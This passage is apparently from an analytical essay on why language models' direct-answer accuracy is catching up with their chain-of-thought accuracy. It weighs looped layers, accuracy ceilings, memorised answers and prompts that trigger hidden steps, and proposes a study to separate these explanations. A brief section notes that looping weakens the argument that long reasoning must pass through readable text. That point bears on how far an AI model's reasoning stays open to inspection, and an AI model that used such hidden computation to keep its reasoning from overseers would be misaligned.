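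Perplexity also leaves out what happens after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly open-weight reasoning models improve when their base models' perplexity stays the same. They improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure this applies to the leading companies' closed models.

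The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Reasoning models normally write out steps on such tests, so the estimate probably reflects chain-of-thought accuracy more than direct-answer accuracy. Training after pretraining could widen the gap on hard problems by improving the written reasoning while direct answers stay about the same. That may well have happened at OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to such training and the shift to reasoning models.

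### Layers that run more than once

The architectural change that has received the most attention is looping, the reuse of the same layers within one forward pass. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra does this, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

Looping would add serial depth by feeding the top layer's output back into layer 1 for another round before the model writes anything. At seven layers per dependent step, as in the earlier toy example, one round through 22 layers has room for three steps, and two rounds have room for six. The second round needs no additional weights, but it takes as much computation as 22 more layers would.

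In the second round, attention can also read what the first round computed at every earlier position. Looping therefore weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to go through the text. But the number of rounds is limited, so a long enough problem would still need written steps.

Looping may also help by letting a network apply its earlier layers to results from later ones. Suppose a network has learned to multiply in its fifth layer. If a number first appears in the tenth layer, the network can't multiply it unless it has also learned multiplication in a later layer. In a looped network, the fifth layer runs again after the tenth. This might get around the problem that layers often learn to work on numbers in the text but not on numbers that exist only as activations.

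Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes two experiments that support part of this account. In one, researchers trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that lets the user choose the number of loops. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores on GSM8K and a programming test improved with more. In the other, running the layers repeatedly barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step maths.

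These results don't show how much looping narrows the gap. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, and the extra rounds then help with every token it writes, so looping may raise chain-of-thought accuracy as well as direct-answer accuracy. On a benchmark where the model already solves nearly every problem with chain of thought, only direct-answer accuracy has much room to improve.

It is also doubtful that looping explains most of Astra's progress. Raschka thinks that better training methods and data were probably the main cause and that the press overestimated looping's contribution. Pachocki says the depth of OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which also limits how much depth can have contributed. Astra's no-CoT time horizon is about seven times that of the best earlier models, but under the L/s formula, a network with twice the depth can do only twice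 as many dependent steps. However, the small networks that He and colleagues trained gained almost fourfold from a doubling of depth.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra improved clearly on tasks that need serial reasoning and follows chains of up to ten look-ups without error. These results are consistent with Astra having more layers, but better pretraining might equally have enabled the same number of layers to follow longer chains.

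### What a ceiling does to the gap

The gap on an easy benchmark can close even if written steps are as useful as ever. Suppose that a model's time horizon with written steps is always 64 times its horizon without them, and that each new version has horizons eight times as long as the last. The formula P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s) then gives its accuracy on any problem. With the steepness s set to 1 for simplicity, these are the results on an easy set of two-minute problems and a hard set of problems that take people 128 minutes:

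| Version | Direct horizon | Horizon with steps | Easy: direct | Easy: with steps | Easy: gap | Hard: direct | Hard: with steps | Hard: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 2 minutes | 1.5% | 50.0% | 48.5 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 16 minutes | 11.1% | 88.9% | 77.8 | 0.2% | 11.1% | 10.9 |
| 3 | 2 minutes | 2 hours | 50.0% | 98.5% | 48.5 | 1.5% | 50.0% | 48.5 |
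| 4 | 16 minutes | 17 hours | 88.9% | 99.8% | 10.9 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 77.8 |

In versions 2 through 4, written steps always let the model solve problems 64 times as long as it can solve without them. Between versions 2 and 4, however, the gap falls by 67 points on the easy set and rises by 67 points on the hard one. A tester using only one of these sets would wrongly conclude that the model's need for written steps had changed.

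The gap on the easy set also widens before it narrows, much as it did on grade-school problems. Steady improvement in both conditions could have produced the rise and fall seen since 2021, without any change in how much written steps help.

With a steepness of 1, the gap is widest on problems whose human time is the geometric mean of the two horizons. For version 4, that is the square root of 16 × 1,024 minutes, or 128 minutes. The height of the peak depends only on R, the ratio of the two horizons:

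largest gap = (√R − 1) / (√R + 1)

For R = 64, the gap peaks at 7/9, or 77.8 points. If models were getting better at direct answers faster than at written reasoning, R would fall and the peak would drop, to 60 points at R = 16, for example. A falling peak therefore suggests that models need less written reasoning than they used to, while a peak that moves to harder problems but keeps its height suggests general improvement.

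The ceiling is usually below 100% because some answer keys contain errors. Greenblatt thinks probably fewer than 98% of the answers in the competition set are correct. If the true figure is 98%, no honest solver can be expected to score much above that, and Astra's gap on the set is at most about 21 points instead of 23. Opus 4.5 scored 97.6% with reasoning on problems rated 3 or lower for difficulty, so it was probably already at the ceiling there.

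A ceiling on accuracy explains why the gap had to shrink as direct answers improved, but it doesn't explain why they improved.

### Remembered answers

Memorization is one possible explanation. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% when answering well-known problems directly, regardless of their difficulty. These problems came from the MATH benchmark, past AIME papers and past papers from the AMC, the qualifying contest for the AIME.

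On the ten-point scale Greenblatt used, a challenging middle-school problem rates 3 and a typical AIME problem rates 8. A model that works out its answers should solve far fewer of the 8s, which need more calculation or a less obvious idea. A remembered answer is as easy to retrieve for a hard problem as for an easy one. With a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Opus 4.5 should directly solve only about 15% of problems that take a student 20 minutes, or 28% if its success rate falls as gradually as Astra's. A score of 80% or more on hard problems is hard to explain unless the model remembers answers.

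Poor difficulty ratings probably don't explain the flat line. Opus 4.5 produced those ratings, but it also rated the problems in Greenblatt's own set, and there its direct accuracy fell smoothly as the ratings rose. It got only 45% of that set right, although most of the problems came from a middle-school contest, yet it solved more than four in five AIME problems. It has very probably seen the AIME answers.

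Greenblatt's set looked clean for several reasons besides the smooth decline. Most of its problems are obscure or too easy for companies to be likely to train on, and most of the answers don't appear right beside the questions in the original documents. About 40 problems came from a Harvard–MIT tournament held after Opus 4.5's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised them. Greenblatt saw no large differences in accuracy between sources at the same level of difficulty. But 40 problems are too few to detect a modest effect, and by September 2026 the tournament was probably old enough for Astra's training data to include it.

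A smooth decline rules out heavy memorisation but not a little of it. Suppose that a model remembers a share m of the answers, whatever their difficulty, and gets a share c of the others right by working them out:

accuracy = m + (1 − m) × c

On the hardest problems c is close to zero, so direct accuracy is close to m and gives a rough upper limit on how much the model remembers. On the well-known contest problems, that limit is about 80%, which is too high to rule out extensive memorization.

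If memory helps equally with and without steps, it also shrinks the measured gap by a simple factor:

measured gap = (1 − m) × gap on problems the model doesn't remember

Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% on the competition set when answering directly and 90.6% with reasoning. If it had also remembered 30% of the answers, the scores would have been 61.6% and 93.4%. The gap would have fallen from 45 points to 32 without any improvement in its ability to calculate.

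Recall can't be the whole explanation, because direct answers have also improved on problems that no model can have seen. Greenblatt's arithmetic expressions allow more than 60 trillion combinations of numbers, even before counting the choice of operations, and Opus 4.5 got more than four times as many right as GPT-4 did. The GSM-Symbolic check also suggests that recall contributed only a little to the 2024 models' GSM8K scores. Recall is a bigger concern for public competition problems, and for newer models whose training data may include tests that were new in 2024.

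### Old prompts, new replies

Early papers could use a "standard prompt", which gave the question without mentioning steps, as the direct condition. Meincke and colleagues found that newer models often write steps in reply to such a prompt.

If a share w of the supposedly direct replies contain steps, and those replies are as accurate as ordinary written reasoning, the measured gap shrinks in the same way as it does with memory:

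measured gap = (1 − w) × true gap

*Answer First, Reason Later* found that 96.4% of replies included reasoning steps when the prompt specified only the wording of the last sentence. If the true gap were 60 points, such a prompt would produce a measured gap of about 2 points. A researcher who repeated a 2022 experiment with the same problems and prompts could therefore see the gap almost disappear even though the model was no better at answering without steps.

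Unnoticed reasoning steps are unlikely to explain Astra's scores. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports no reasoning tokens in the 71,000 replies from its filler experiments. The testers had to rely on OpenAI's interface for that count, and they ran Astra with reasoning set to low, not off. But a reply that starts with the final answer leaves little room for unnoticed steps.

A token count doesn't include extra rounds through the layers. If the press report about looping is right, Astra may do more sequential work than GPT-4 before it writes a token. The comparison is still valid because both models give direct answers, but one forward pass may no longer involve the same amount of computation.

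### A study that would separate the explanations

The results so far come from different problems, prompts and models, so it is hard to say how much each explanation contributes. A better study would use about 1,000 new word problems and 1,000 public ones of the same difficulty, ranging from a few seconds to several hours of a student's time. Difficulty should be measured by timing students, not estimated by a language model. The new problems should have no published answers until the tests are over.

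Every model should then answer each problem in three ways:

1. With the old standard prompt, which doesn't mention steps.
2. With a direct prompt that leaves room only for the answer, after which the tester counts the tokens and reads a sample of the replies.
3. With written steps and a length limit generous enough that the model can finish.

The tester should report unreadable replies separately and give both scores for each level of difficulty, along with the number of problems the model got right in only one condition. With 1,000 problems in each set and gaps of about 45 points, the study could detect a difference of about five points between the gaps on new and public problems.

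The models should span several generations from the same company, because direct-answer scores differ so much between companies. OpenAI's models would be a natural choice, since the company has published their perplexities. The tester should run them all at about the same time, in case problems sent to a company end up in the training data of its next model. Testing an open model with an adjustable number of loops would show the effect of extra depth alone.

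These are the results that would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Result between one generation and the next |
|---|---|
| Models compute more before writing | On new problems, the direct horizon grows faster than the horizon with steps, and the largest gap gets smaller |
| Ceiling | Both horizons grow by about the same factor, and the gap narrows on easy problems while it widens on hard ones |
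| Recall | The gap narrows on public problems but not on new ones of the same difficulty |
| Changed comparison | The gap narrows with the old prompt but not when every direct reply is a bare answer |

The gap probably fell for more than one reason, and this design could roughly estimate how much each contributed. Suppose the gap on easy public problems falls from 60 points to 10 with the old prompt, but only to 25 when the tester ensures that direct replies contain no steps. Then unnoticed steps account for 15 points of the 50-point fall. If the gap on new problems of the same difficulty falls only to 35, recall accounts for another 10. The remaining 25 points would come from better direct answers. Results on the harder problems would then show whether the model had improved at working without text in particular or had become better at maths both with and without steps.
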